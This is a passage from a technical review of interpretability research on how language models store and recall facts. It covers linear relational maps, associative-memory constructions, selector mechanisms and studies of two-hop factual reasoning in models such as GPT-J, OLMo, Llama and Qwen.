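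This result makes the maps less specific than get_capital, but not necessarily less like functions, because a get_country that accepts cities, landmarks and dishes is still a function, only more general than one that accepts just cities. The result fits enrich-then-select particularly well, because the same selector could read "Italy" from the vectors for Rome, the Colosseum and pizza if earlier layers had added it to them.

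Overlap also helps explain why the maps can be compressed. The 47 separate matrices contain about 788 million numbers in total. Christ and colleagues trained a small shared network that reduces the subject's vector and a vector for the relation to a few numbers each, combines them in a three-way table, and expands the result into an answer. The network had fewer than a million parameters but was more accurate than the separate matrices, which averaged 41%.

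The comparison favours the network because it was trained on the correct answers, while each matrix came from eight examples. On subjects left out of training, a network for the 79 relations averaged 42%, compared with 30% for always guessing the relation's most common answer. It also generalised to new relations only if they closely resembled one in the training set. The exception was arithmetic, where the network, after training on relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 9", produced maps for additions and subtractions it hadn't been trained on, with about 96% accuracy. A rule connects each of these arithmetic relations to the next, but no comparable rule connects capitals to currencies.

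### Predicting the fit without the relation

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) examines why linear maps work for some relations and not others. In OLMo-3-7B, a 2025 model with public training data, faithfulness was 87.5% for capitals (21 of 24 countries, including those used to build the map) and 7.5% for people's fathers.

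Their *entity lens* adapts the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. To apply it to Poland, they take the neutral prompt "Poland is known for" and calculate Jacobians for the same prompt with other countries. They then compute

$$\text{lens}(s) = \text{mean}_i \big[ J_i\,(s - s_i) \big]$$

and decode the result into a ranking of the vocabulary. For Russia, words such as "vodka" and "Kremlin" should come out on top, because they distinguish it from other countries. The relation matters only afterwards, when the researchers look up how highly the lens ranked the answer that the model gives to a question about, say, the capital.

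Across 28 relations, this ranking predicted faithfulness with a rank correlation of 0.7355. The table converts the lens scores into approximate ranks.

| Relation | Subjects per answer | Faithfulness | Median rank of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| City to country | 1.3 | 89% | 3 |
| Country to capital | 1.0 | 88% | 7 |
| Landmark to continent | 189 | 92% | 270 |
| Star to constellation | 11.7 | 47% | 3,200 |
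| Person to father | 1.0 | 7% | 5,100 |
| Person to university | 1.3 | 59% | 24,000 |
| Company to CEO | 1.0 | 5% | 32,000 |

A linear map for capitals works well largely because Poland's vector is already associated with Warsaw, even without a question about capitals. Company vectors rarely have such an association with their CEOs.

The number of subjects that share an answer explains some of the exceptions. If a relation has only a few possible answers, a map can be faithful even when the answer isn't prominent in the subject's vector. The relation between landmarks and continents is an extreme case, because 74% of its answers in the dataset are Antarctica. When nearly every subject has its own answer, as with fathers and CEOs, faithfulness tends to be even lower than the lens predicts, though capitals are an exception. Adjusting for the number of subjects per answer raised the correlation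 slightly, to 0.757.

The correlation was lower in six other models, between 0.43 and 0.69. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, the ordinary logit lens was a better predictor. The correlation also depended heavily on the wording of the neutral prompt. In Qwen3 8B, eight versions of the prompt gave correlations from 0.24 to 0.73.

Rohweder and colleagues also found flaws in Hernandez's dataset, which most studies of these maps use. Scoring checks only the first token of an answer, and for 54 of 91 people the model's predicted university began with "University". A map can match that token without identifying any university, so the 59% in the table is hard to interpret. Both relations whose answers are years initially scored 100% because the tokenizer split off the space before the year, so the map only had to predict the space. The corrected scores were 74% and 79%.

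The model also misidentifies some subjects because of their names. The vector for the actor Barry Sobel decoded to words associated with a rabbi of the same surname, and the vector for a star called "rho01 Cnc" decoded to "machining". In such cases, a poor fit may mean that the model has misidentified the subject, regardless of how it recalls facts.

### Swapping capital for largest city

The best test of whether a map is specific to capitals uses countries like Australia, where the capital isn't the largest city. Rohweder and colleagues found 22 such countries for which OLMo-3-7B gives both cities correctly. They built one map for capitals and another for largest cities, then swapped the matrices but kept the offsets in place. The table shows how many of the 22 countries each combination of matrix and offset got right.

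| Offset | Its own matrix | The other relation's matrix | A matrix for currencies | No matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Largest city | 12 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

The map still gives capitals when the matrix for largest cities is combined with the offset for capitals. The choice between Canberra and Sydney therefore depends mainly on the offset, which is the same vector for every country. The matrix supplies the information specific to Australia, and even a matrix for currencies does this about half as well.

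This resembles the cruder method of reaching Canberra, in which "Australia" and "capital" each add support for it separately. The matrix alone also isn't get_capital, since the matrix for get_largest_city can replace it with little loss.

The sample is small, and the map failed on ten of the 22 countries. It gave Paris for Morocco and Ivory Coast, and Geneva for Switzerland, as if it returned a city strongly associated with the country. For Kazakhstan and Vietnam it repeated the country's name. It got seven capitals right for the nine countries in the original dataset, but only five for the 13 countries that Rohweder and colleagues added, which appear less often in text.

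The division of labour is different for word forms. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested GPT-J with the matrix alone and with the offset included:

| Type of relation | Matrix alone | Matrix and offset |
|---|---|---|
| Word forms, such as plurals | 90% | 95% |
| Facts and word meanings | 40% | 61% |

An offset without a matrix could not reproduce the word forms. Llama-7b showed a similar pattern, including for plurals in several languages other than English. Forming a plural mostly preserves the word and changes one feature of it, and a matrix can do this the same way for every noun. Of all the relations tested, the word-form relations come closest to a shared operation, perhaps because they follow rules that the model could learn.

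### A thousand shared mentions

How often a fact appears in training text also affects the fit. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often subjects and their answers appeared together in the training data of GPT-J and two OLMo models. They built maps for 24 relations at several stages of the OLMo models' training. A relation's average count correlated strongly (0.82) with how often the backwards edit succeeded.

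In OLMo-7B, edits succeeded more than 90% of the time, on average, for relations whose pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times in the training data. The same success rate required about 2,000 co-occurrences in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. Relations that reached these counts early in training already had good maps by then, so the count matters more than the total amount of training. With only three models, the effect of model size is uncertain.

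The model's better knowledge of common facts doesn't seem to fully explain why the maps fit better. Accuracy closely follows the success of edits, but there are exceptions. OLMo-7B named 84% of stars' constellations correctly, while edits succeeded only 44% of the time. Each star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. The model can evidently recall rare facts in a way that a single map doesn't capture, perhaps by storing them as separate entries. Confusing star names may also explain part of the gap.

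Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link in OLMo-3-7B, where shared mentions had a correlation of 0.46 with faithfulness, well below that of the entity lens. They measured agreement with the model instead of successful edits, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Frequency could still be the underlying cause if repeated mentions make Warsaw prominent in Poland's vector.

### Reading an answer or computing it

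A good fit doesn't show whether the map finds the capital or only reads out what earlier layers put in the country's vector. Several results favour the second possibility: the map fails on the starting vectors, trained readouts work on new subjects, and the lens ranks capitals highly even when capitals aren't mentioned.

Hernandez and colleagues also tested the maps on prompts meant to mislead GPT-J. One prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then asked for the capital again. On almost 12,000 such prompts, covering many relations, the model's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time. Applying the relation's map to the subject's vector gave the true answer 54% of the time. So the map can recover "London" from the vector for "England" even when the model outputs "Oslo", which means the information available in the vector isn't always what determines the output.

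Still, the successful edits mean that the model often uses this information. A selector would explain both results, because it normally reads the capital from the country's vector but can be outweighed by heads that copy "Oslo" from the prompt. In that case, the supposed function's argument is a vector that already contains the answer, and most of the recall happened when the early layers produced that vector.

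A poor fit is harder to interpret, because it might mean that the model stores the facts separately, that the step is nonlinear, or that the method missed a linear structure. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, found examples of missed linear structure in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained linear probes on thousands of sentences to predict how the model would answer questions about them, such as which tense a sentence is in. The probes worked well for tense in both models, while maps built from derivatives did not. But a trained probe can also find information that the model never uses, and these probes chose from at most 20 answers.

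Linearity may also be limited as evidence about mechanisms. *All or None* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, if two models give identical probabilities for every text, a relation is linear in both or in neither. The theorem concerns final-layer vectors, whereas Hernandez's maps start in the middle layers. Where the theorem applies, a linear fit can't distinguish between models that reach the same outputs by different mechanisms.

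Invented subjects are a different kind of test, because a table has no entry for a landmark that doesn't exist. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models 200 questions about made-up subjects for each of 15 relations. One model placed the nonexistent Tedoso Hall in the United States. All four models invented more answers and refused less often on relations with a better linear fit, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

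This would happen if linear relations use a mechanism that accepts any subject, but also if an offset promotes countries in general, with the United States as a safe guess. Lu and colleagues tried to control for how concentrated a relation's answers are, but couldn't fully separate the two explanations. They also didn't intervene on the mechanism, so they showed only a correlation between linearity and invented answers.

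## Small transformers trained on known facts

A researcher never knows exactly what a model has learned from real facts. GPT-J may have stored a person's birthplace, or it may have inferred it from the name. If researchers train a small transformer only on facts they invent, they know every fact in its training data. If they also assign answers to subjects at random, the model can't infer an answer from spelling or a general rule, so it has to store each one. They can also replace all the facts at once and see which part of the model has to change.

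Work of this kind describes three places where a model could store facts: its weights, the subjects' vectors and the answers' vectors. These correspond roughly to pairwise storage, enrich-then-select and the shared operation, respectively.

### Storing pairs in a matrix

Like the linear lookup table for capitals, an *associative memory* is a matrix with one term per stored fact. Here each key k stands for a subject and a relation, such as Poland and capital, and v is the vector for the answer. Multiplying the matrix by a key retrieves the answer along with some interference:

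$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}, \qquad W k_j = v_j\,(k_j \cdot k_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i\,(k_i \cdot k_j) .$$

If the keys are all at right angles, the second sum is zero, but a space with d dimensions has room for only d such keys. It has room for many more random vectors, which are nearly at right angles to each other. With F facts and random vectors of length one, the right answer scores about 1 and interference typically changes a score by √F/d. For 4,096 facts in 512 dimensions, that is 0.125, and the highest of the 4,095 wrong scores would usually be about 0.45. The memory would therefore nearly always return the right answer, although it holds eight times as many facts as it has dimensions.

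The matrix can therefore store a number of facts roughly proportional to d², its number of weights. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025) proved that the capacity of both matrices and MLPs grows this way. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact if the number of weights in either its attention or its MLP grows in proportion to the number of facts, ignoring logarithmic factors.

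In this theory, the vector for Poland is random and contains nothing about Warsaw. All the facts about Poland are in the weights, as pairwise storage requires.

### MLPs built to hold facts

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, calculated weights for MLPs that hold a chosen list of facts. One part of such an MLP turns each key into a short code for its answer, and a final matrix expands the code into a vector that scores highest with the right answer. *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025), a post by Hazy Research, the Stanford group behind the paper, explains why the code can be short. After a random projection, the right answer still scores highest as long as the number of dimensions grows with the logarithm of the number of answers, so doubling the number of answers adds only a fixed amount to the code's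 length.

For some sets of vectors, the number of parameters this method needs is within a constant factor of the minimum that information theory allows. In practice it needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the construction by Nichani and colleagues. It also handles vectors that cluster in certain directions, as those in real models do. According to Hazy Research's *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025), earlier constructions failed entirely on such vectors.

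Dugan and colleagues then put their MLPs into one-layer transformers and replaced one MLP with another that stored different facts. Without further training, the transformer gave the new answers accurately, and its loss on words unrelated to the facts rose by only about 3%. The rest of the model had learned to send a key to the MLP and use its output, whatever facts the MLP stored. For changing 10% of the facts, replacing the whole MLP scored twice as high as ROME and similar editing methods.

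These transformers resemble a program that looks up capitals in a separate file. The program uses the same routine for every country, but the file stores each capital as a separate entry. However, the researchers built the MLPs themselves and modified the transformer to use them. The exchange therefore shows that a transformer can work this way, but not that ordinary training leads to it.

In July 2026, Garcia, Liu and colleagues, in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, gave a much simpler recipe. They choose two input matrices A and G at random and multiply their outputs together, number by number, to get φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx). The output matrix is then a sum of stored pairs, as in an ordinary associative memory, with φ(k) in place of k. For an input q, the MLP gives

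$$\text{MLP}(q) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_i v_i\,\big(\phi(k_i)\cdot\phi(q)\big) .$$

For random A and G, the similarity in parentheses is on average proportional to the square of k · q. Squaring reduces an overlap of 0.1 to 0.01, so the wrong entries interfere much less than they would in a single matrix. The MLP can therefore hold more facts than a matrix with the same number of dimensions.

This MLP can be built without training, but on its own it needed about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained one. A version that fits the output matrix to the facts needed no more than 3 times as many when the MLP was part of a transformer. Garcia and colleagues still want to find out how pretrained models store facts.

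### A vector that holds all its answers

Nichani's theory keeps the subjects' vectors fixed, while ordinary training adjusts them. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that training the vectors changes what the MLP has to do. In their construction, Poland's vector consists of one block per relation, each containing a code for the answer. The MLP keeps the block for the queried relation and sets the others to zero.

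Suppose Warsaw has the code (1, −1, 1) and Polish has the code (−1, −1, 1). Poland's vector contains both. The relation gives each block a penalty p, which is 0 for the block it needs and at least 2 for every other block. The MLP then replaces each number z in a block with

$$[z-p]_+ - [-z-p]_+ ,$$

where [ ]₊ turns negative numbers into zero. With p = 0, the result is z itself, so the code for Warsaw passes through unchanged when the relation is "capital". With p = 2, both brackets are negative for z = 1 and for z = −1, so the code for Polish disappears. The formula contains nothing about Poland. The same MLP would extract Beijing from China's vector, or the capital of an invented country from a vector built in the same format.

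This design also works without the MLP. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a version in which one attention head per relation copies the right block, much as the subject heads in Pythia extract particular types of attribute.

To see whether training produces something similar, they trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with between 2 and 16 relations, for up to 65,536 facts. Every relation used the same 4,096 answers and randomly assigned a different one to each subject. Attention averaged the tokens, so it couldn't select among them. In a control experiment, the subjects' vectors stayed at their random starting values while the rest of the model trained as usual.

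With 16 relations, the smallest model that learned every fact had 128 dimensions when it could adjust the subjects' vectors and 512 when those vectors were frozen. The researchers tried only six sizes, from 32 to 768, so the true minimum could be anywhere between 64 and 128 in the first case and between 256 and 512 in the second.

The difference between learned and frozen vectors grows with the number of subjects. Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the number of relations at 8, varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, and found the smallest dimension that gave 95% accuracy. With learned vectors, each doubling of the number of subjects added about the same number of dimensions. With frozen vectors and an MLP of fixed width, each doubling roughly doubled the required dimension. When the MLP's width also grew with the dimension, the required dimension rose with the square root of the number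 of subjects. A table in the weights would produce both frozen results, since its number of weights must grow in proportion to the number of facts.

### Changing one answer, then all of them

Ravfogel and colleagues next tested whether the subjects' vectors contained the answers. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from some subjects' vectors to their answers and tested it on the other subjects. The maps were almost perfect with learned vectors and enough dimensions, but accuracy was at chance with frozen vectors. Since the facts are random, the learned vectors must contain the answers.

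They then used the maps backwards, as Hernandez and colleagues did in GPT-J, to change one attribute of a subject. This time they also checked the subject's other attributes. If A is the share of cases in which the answer changed as intended and C is the share of answers for other relations that stayed the same, the *selectivity* score is

$$\text{selectivity} = \sqrt{A\,C} .$$

An edit that always changed the capital but left only a quarter of the other answers intact would score 50%. A fixed offset for each relation would do badly on this test. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the scores as high wherever the model had enough capacity, but show them only in a plot. They also tried each edit with different numbers of directions from the map and reported the best score, which makes the result look somewhat better.

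Li and colleagues looked for this separation in Llama-3.1-8B, using the languages of cities, but did not find it. A pretrained model may mix its attributes more than the small model does, or they may have missed the right part of the vector.

The last experiment replaced all the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained model, assigned new random answers for every subject and relation, and calculated new subject vectors from which the old maps would read the new answers:

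$$s_{\text{new}} = \big[\,a_1 \,|\, a_2 \,|\, \dots \,|\, a_R\,\big]\; \big[\,W_1 \,|\, W_2 \,|\, \dots \,|\, W_R\,\big]^{+} .$$

Here each a is the vector of a new answer, each W is the map for a relation, and + marks an approximate inverse. The MLP had never processed any of these facts, and it could not use the new vectors if it were a table of old facts.

The frozen model recalled the new facts with accuracy the researchers call "substantial". They again plot the result without giving a number in the text. The errors may come from the vectors rather than the MLP. With 16 relations and 128 dimensions, the formula has to satisfy 2,048 equations with 128 numbers, which is generally impossible to do exactly. Some of the new answers may therefore have been too weakly encoded in the vectors for any selector to read.

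The control makes the result much more convincing. When Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the procedure on the model trained with frozen vectors, accuracy on the new facts was close to chance. Although both models had the same architecture and had learned the same kind of facts, training produced a selector when it could change the subjects' vectors and a table when it could not.

Replacing the MLP in Dugan's transformers gives them new facts, whereas in Ravfogel's the facts change with the subject vectors while the MLP stays the same. A user could not tell the two kinds of transformer apart just by asking them questions.

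### Where 65,536 facts take up space

A selector needs a much smaller MLP than a lookup table does, but the model still has to store the facts somewhere. Each answer is one of 4,096 possibilities, so specifying it takes log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. The table compares the two designs for N = 4,096 subjects and R = 16 relations. The theory gives only growth rates, so the comparison omits all constant factors.

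| Design | Parameters that hold the facts | Parameters in the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Table in the MLP | N × R × log₂ N = 786,432 | 786,432 |
| Selector | N × (R × log₂ N) = 786,432 | (R × log₂ N)² = 36,864 |

The first row uses the most efficient kind of table, which Dugan and colleagues' method achieves for some sets of vectors. In the second row, each of the 4,096 subjects has a vector of 192 numbers. The total for the facts is the same in both rows, but the MLP in the second is about 21 times smaller because it contains only the rule for selecting.

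The omitted constants are large. Ravfogel and colleagues' proof uses 1,153 dimensions for this case, about nine times the 128 that the trained model needed. The trained model has only 8 numbers per relation, fewer than the 12 that a code of ones and minus ones would require. Its vectors must therefore pack answers more tightly than the separate blocks in the proof, either by letting them overlap or by using finer differences between numbers.

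### Facts in the answers' vectors

The shared operation can also work exactly, provided that the answers cooperate. In an appendix, Ravfogel and colleagues consider relations that never share an answer. Each subject has a code p, each relation has a code c, and the vector for an answer combines the two:

$$\underbrace{(p,\,0)}_{\text{Poland}} + \underbrace{(0,\,c)}_{\text{capital}} = \underbrace{(p,\,c)}_{\text{Warsaw}} .$$

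Here, get_capital(x) = x + d, with the same d for every country. The model needs neither a table nor a selector, and a vector of 96 numbers would be enough for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. The fact that Warsaw belongs to Poland is stored in Warsaw's vector. Adding d works only because training has already put each capital's vector in the right place, although the offset can look like a function that computes the capital.

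Each answer can belong to only one subject and one relation, which rules out languages that several countries share. Even Warsaw would violate this condition if the model also had to recall Poland's largest city, because the two relations have different codes but the same answer. Real capitals satisfy the condition only approximately.

Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments can't show whether training would find this solution, because simple addition would not work on their data. Every answer occurs once in each relation, usually with a different subject each time. The experiments therefore compare tables with selectors and leave out the account closest to the get_capital analogy. Repeating them with a separate set of answers for each relation would test that account more fairly.

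### When training finds the table

Even when a network can provably hold a certain number of facts, training may not find the right weights. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analyses the first few steps of training in a one-layer transformer with fixed random vectors. Each input was a sequence of random words, one of which was marked. The model had to learn to attend to the marked word and give the answer paired with it.

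For short sequences, the model could store almost as many facts as its size allowed, from almost the smallest possible number of examples. For longer sequences, it needed either more parameters or more examples, because the irrelevant words made it harder to learn where to attend. When the random input weights of the MLP are the main source of noise, doubling the sequence length quadruples the number of examples needed. Part of this increase is unavoidable for methods that learn from the same kind of gradient information.

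Vural and colleagues' theory covers only three training steps, although longer training gave similar patterns. The model also could not become a selector, because its vectors were fixed.

A model that already stores a table of facts can learn to use it in new ways very quickly. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* starts with an MLP that holds all the facts and trains only the attention. The model receives two examples, such as Poland and Warsaw followed by Turkey and Ankara, and then a new country. It must output the relation first and then the answer. Two examples can be necessary because Warsaw is both Poland's capital and its largest city, while Ankara is Turkey's capital but not its largest city.

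The MLP in this study can be queried in several directions. Given Poland and Warsaw together, it returns the relations that connect them. The difficulty is that the attention layer adds the words of both examples into one vector, so the MLP could also match Poland with Ankara and Turkey with Warsaw. Suppose attention gives weight a to each word in the first example and weight b to each word in the second. The MLP squares its inputs, so the relation that fits the examples beats one that fits the crossed pairs by

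$$(2a)^2 + (2b)^2 - 2(a+b)^2 = 2(a-b)^2 .$$

If all four words have the same weight, the difference is zero and the model can't tell the relations apart. It therefore has to weight the words within each example equally but the two examples differently. The paper proves that training arrives at this pattern, and in experiments as few as eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. The same kind of pattern appeared when the MLP had learned its facts through training instead of having them built in.

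Eight sequences can cover only a small fraction of the facts, yet the model learned to answer questions about the rest. It had learned only how to query a table, so such rapid generalisation doesn't show that a model has learned a function like get_capital. The same caution applies to function vectors and task vectors. The small model's training also included the name of the relation as an intermediate step, which helped considerably. Without that step, a model restricted to the same kind of training can't get more than a third of the answers right.

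### From random facts to Llama and Qwen

Ravfogel and colleagues trained another one-layer transformer on text closer to ordinary language, using roughly 184,000 sentences about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. It learned 99.4% of the facts in a large sample. Linear maps recovered the right answer for 71% of new subjects from the vectors before the layer, but only 52% from the vectors after it. At the subject's position, the layer has to predict the next word of the sentence, which is usually not the answer, so training does less to make it preserve the information there.

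Most names in this model had several tokens. In a similar experiment with one token per name, the maps recovered over 97%. When a name has several tokens, the model first has to combine them, as Pythia's early layers do with athletes' names.

In a large model, the early layers would also have to store the facts about Michael Jordan in their weights and add them to the vector at the end of his name. The early MLPs would then be tables keyed by subject, and later layers could read the vector with a selector. This agrees with what Meng, Geva and their colleagues found in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but Ravfogel's one-layer models contain only the selector step.

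Ravfogel and colleagues used readouts but no interventions on pretrained models. For each relation in five models, they fitted a linear map from the subject's vector to the output vector for the answer's first token, then tested it on held-out subjects. The table shows how often the correct token ranked first in the whole vocabulary at each model's best layer.

| Subjects | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
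|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 65% | 66% |
| Companies | 52% | 51% | 59% |
| Buildings | 49% | 46% | 59% |
| Programming languages | 48% | 48% | 55% |
| Films | 33% | 40% | 46% |

These figures are far above random guessing, but real facts are easier to guess than random facts. A person's name often suggests a country, a language and a gender, so a map could get these right even if the model had stored nothing about the person. The readouts for people already worked fairly well on the starting vectors, before any layer had acted. On a measure based on 1/rank, they averaged 0.44 on those vectors and 0.69 at the best layer. The improvement is better evidence of enrichment than the 0.69 alone.

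The models may also not know all the facts in the first dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on a second dataset, which reduces this problem because it contains only Wikipedia facts for which the right first token was among the model's top three predictions. The maps were right 53% to 55% of the time in three models, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 86% for the languages people speak, a relation with relatively few common answers. Scoring only the first token also has the weakness that Rohweder and colleagues found in Hernandez's data.

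The answers were easiest to read at widely varying depths. Ravfogel and colleagues place this point roughly 50% to 80% of the way through the network, but it was the last layer for all five categories in Qwen2.5-0.5B and layer 8 of 32 for programming languages in Llama-3.1-8B. If a selector reads the subject's vector in the middle of the network, information that is clearest at the end may come too late for it to use.

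A model doesn't necessarily use an answer that can be read from its internal vectors. Hernandez and colleagues' edits in GPT-J changed the intended answers, but the researchers didn't check whether the subject's other attributes stayed the same. To apply the selectivity test, a researcher could change Poland's capital to Kraków in Llama's internal vector and then ask about Poland's language, currency and continent. If only the capital changed, and the same held for many countries and relations, a pretrained model would have passed one of the tests used to identify the selector in the small model.

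## Chaining two relations: can one lookup feed another?

A reusable get_capital should also accept a country that the model has to infer. For example, a prompt might ask for the capital of the country where Taq-i Kisra, a ruined palace, stands. The prompt doesn't mention Iraq, so the model has to work out the country and then recall its capital, Baghdad. Researchers call this a two-hop question and the unnamed country its *bridge entity*.

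Chaining two relations is a harder test than asking about a country by name, because the early layers that add information to a country's vector may already have run by the time the model computes "Iraq". A table in the remaining layers could still supply Baghdad, so success is better evidence that a lookup can use a computed input than that the lookup isn't a table.

A model can also skip the first step and link Taq-i Kisra directly to Baghdad. The city is about 35 kilometres away, so texts about the palace often mention it. Experimenters have to exclude such associations, or check whether the model represents Iraq internally.

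### The singer, then his mother

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for both steps in the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first step, they applied the logit lens at the end of the song's title and recorded the score for "Stevie Wonder". They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist". If the description had no effect on the score, the original wording would give the higher score about half the time. When the song changed, the original wording gave the higher score at the best layer for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest. When the relation changed, the corresponding figures were 63% and 76%.

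For the second step, they nudged the same vector in the direction that most increased Stevie Wonder's score and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, this happened for 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts in the three models, compared with 50% by chance. The second step therefore did not improve with model size, although the first step, identifying the singer, did.

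Both steps succeeded on up to 46% of prompts in the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time, so the combined figure adds little evidence that one step feeds the other. The second test also counts a change of any size in the right direction as a success. The second step did much better on some types of question, succeeding in 82% to 89% of cases when the prompt identified a country by its anthem and asked for its president.

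In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to find out when each step happens. They wrote 82,020 questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and tested six Llama and Pythia models. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped questions that a model could still answer with part of the wording missing. For example, they dropped this one if the model still answered "Yoko Ono" when the song or the word "performer" was removed. They then used a method called Patchscopes, which inserts internal vectors into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what each vector represents.

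For correctly answered questions, the vector at "Imagine", or at the equivalent position in other questions, produced a description of the bridge entity, such as John Lennon, in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 7.7 on average, and the final answer first became readable at the last position at layer 16.9. In the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, these averages were much closer, at layers 27.1 and 30.7. In all six models, MLPs at the last position promoted the predicted word more often than attention did, which is consistent with a late role for MLPs in recalling capitals.

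Biran and colleagues suspected that some questions fail because the bridge entity appears after the layers that store the second fact. They tested this by *back-patching*, which means copying a vector from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and letting the model continue from there. This repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and position. A failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so the figures assume the best choice of layers for each question and may include some repairs that happened by chance.

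Back-patching amounts to calling the early lookup again with an argument that was computed too late for the first call. Without back-patching, the model would need Lennon's spouse stored in its later layers as well as its early ones to answer reliably.

The order of the steps is less certain than it appears from Biran's averages. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the answer to a later step is often easier to decode at the last position than the answer to an earlier one, even in shallow layers. The surrounding words may make an answer likely before the model has fully identified the bridge entity.

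### Both facts known, wrong answer

A model with a get_country and a reusable get_capital should nearly always be able to combine them. Khandelwal and Pavlick, in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested this on 18 tasks, including these five:

| First step | Second step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark to country | Country to capital | Taq-i Kisra → Iraq → Baghdad |
| Film to director | Director to birth year | Cape Fear → Martin Scorsese → 1942 |
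| Word to antonym | English to Spanish | bogus → authentic → auténtico |
| Product to company | Company to CEO | NES-101 → Nintendo → Shuntaro Furukawa |
| Add 100 | Double | 922 → 1022 → 2044 |

Each prompt contained ten worked examples that gave only the input and the final answer, so the model had to infer the task. The researchers left out landmarks located in the capital itself, which removed the easiest shortcut.

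They measured the *compositionality gap*, which is the share of questions a model gets wrong out of those whose two steps it can do separately. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. They then tested models of different sizes on four tasks, including finding the capital of the country where a park is located. The gap fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39% in the 405-billion-parameter version, but most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes. An instruction-tuned version of the largest model did no better than the 70-billion-parameter one. In the OLMo 2 family, the gap fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion.

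Some of these failures probably have nothing to do with chaining. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2" to the prompt, the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it, though a gap remained.

Models released since then still have the problem. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their written reasoning switched off. The models chained two facts from memory correctly only 37% to 64% of the time, although they could recall each fact separately. With four or more steps, accuracy was at most 12%. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, hidden among 16 decoy chains, all three models were at least 94% accurate on chains of up to three steps. Large models can therefore follow a chain, and their difficulty is in using one recalled fact to recall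 another.

Smaller models struggle to chain two relations even when both facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, then asked for the birth year of one of these other people. No model reliably beat the 33% guessing rate, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, though the standard transformers of that size reached about 50% when the prompt contained no other text. All the models could repeat a directly stated birth year almost perfectly.

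Timing may not be the only obstacle. According to *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), fine-tuning stores a new fact as an answer to output, while the second step needs an entity as input. In the programming analogy, get_country would return its result in a format that get_capital can't use. The study also reports that facts stored in the right format combine more often than facts the model already had.

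### With and without a visible intermediate answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick also examined how models succeed, using the logit lens to look for an intermediate answer, much as Merullo and colleagues had looked for "Poland" before "Warsaw". For 82% of the questions that the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered correctly, the intermediate answer either ranked first or second at some layer or never got near the top.

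When a model had to find a word's antonym and then translate it into Spanish, the English antonym was nearly always visible as an intermediate step. When it had to go from a film to its director's birth year, the director was almost never visible. The researchers call the first kind of processing compositional and the second direct. Accuracy on a task was only weakly related to how visible the intermediate answer was (r² = 0.22), so a model can do well with either kind.

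Word-vector arithmetic predicts much of the difference between tasks in how visible the intermediate answer is. For each task, the researchers fitted one offset from the input's starting vector to the unembedding row for the final answer. The better this offset fitted, the less visible the intermediate answer was (r² = 0.65 across tasks, and between 0.61 and 0.75 in four other models). One possible interpretation is that Llama 3 treats "birth year of the film's director" as a single relation and has a separate shortcut for it, instead of passing the output of get_director to get_birth_year.

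There are reasons to be careful with this result. Only 12 tasks had enough correct answers for the main analysis, and three of them were antonyms followed by translation. The correlation fell to r² = 0.30 when the researchers used a Patchscopes method to read the vectors. Birth years are also easy to fit with an offset. Llama 3 splits "1942" into "194" and "2", and the fit uses only the first token, so most answers would be similar decades. The lens may also miss the director, because it searches for the first token of a name, such as "Martin".

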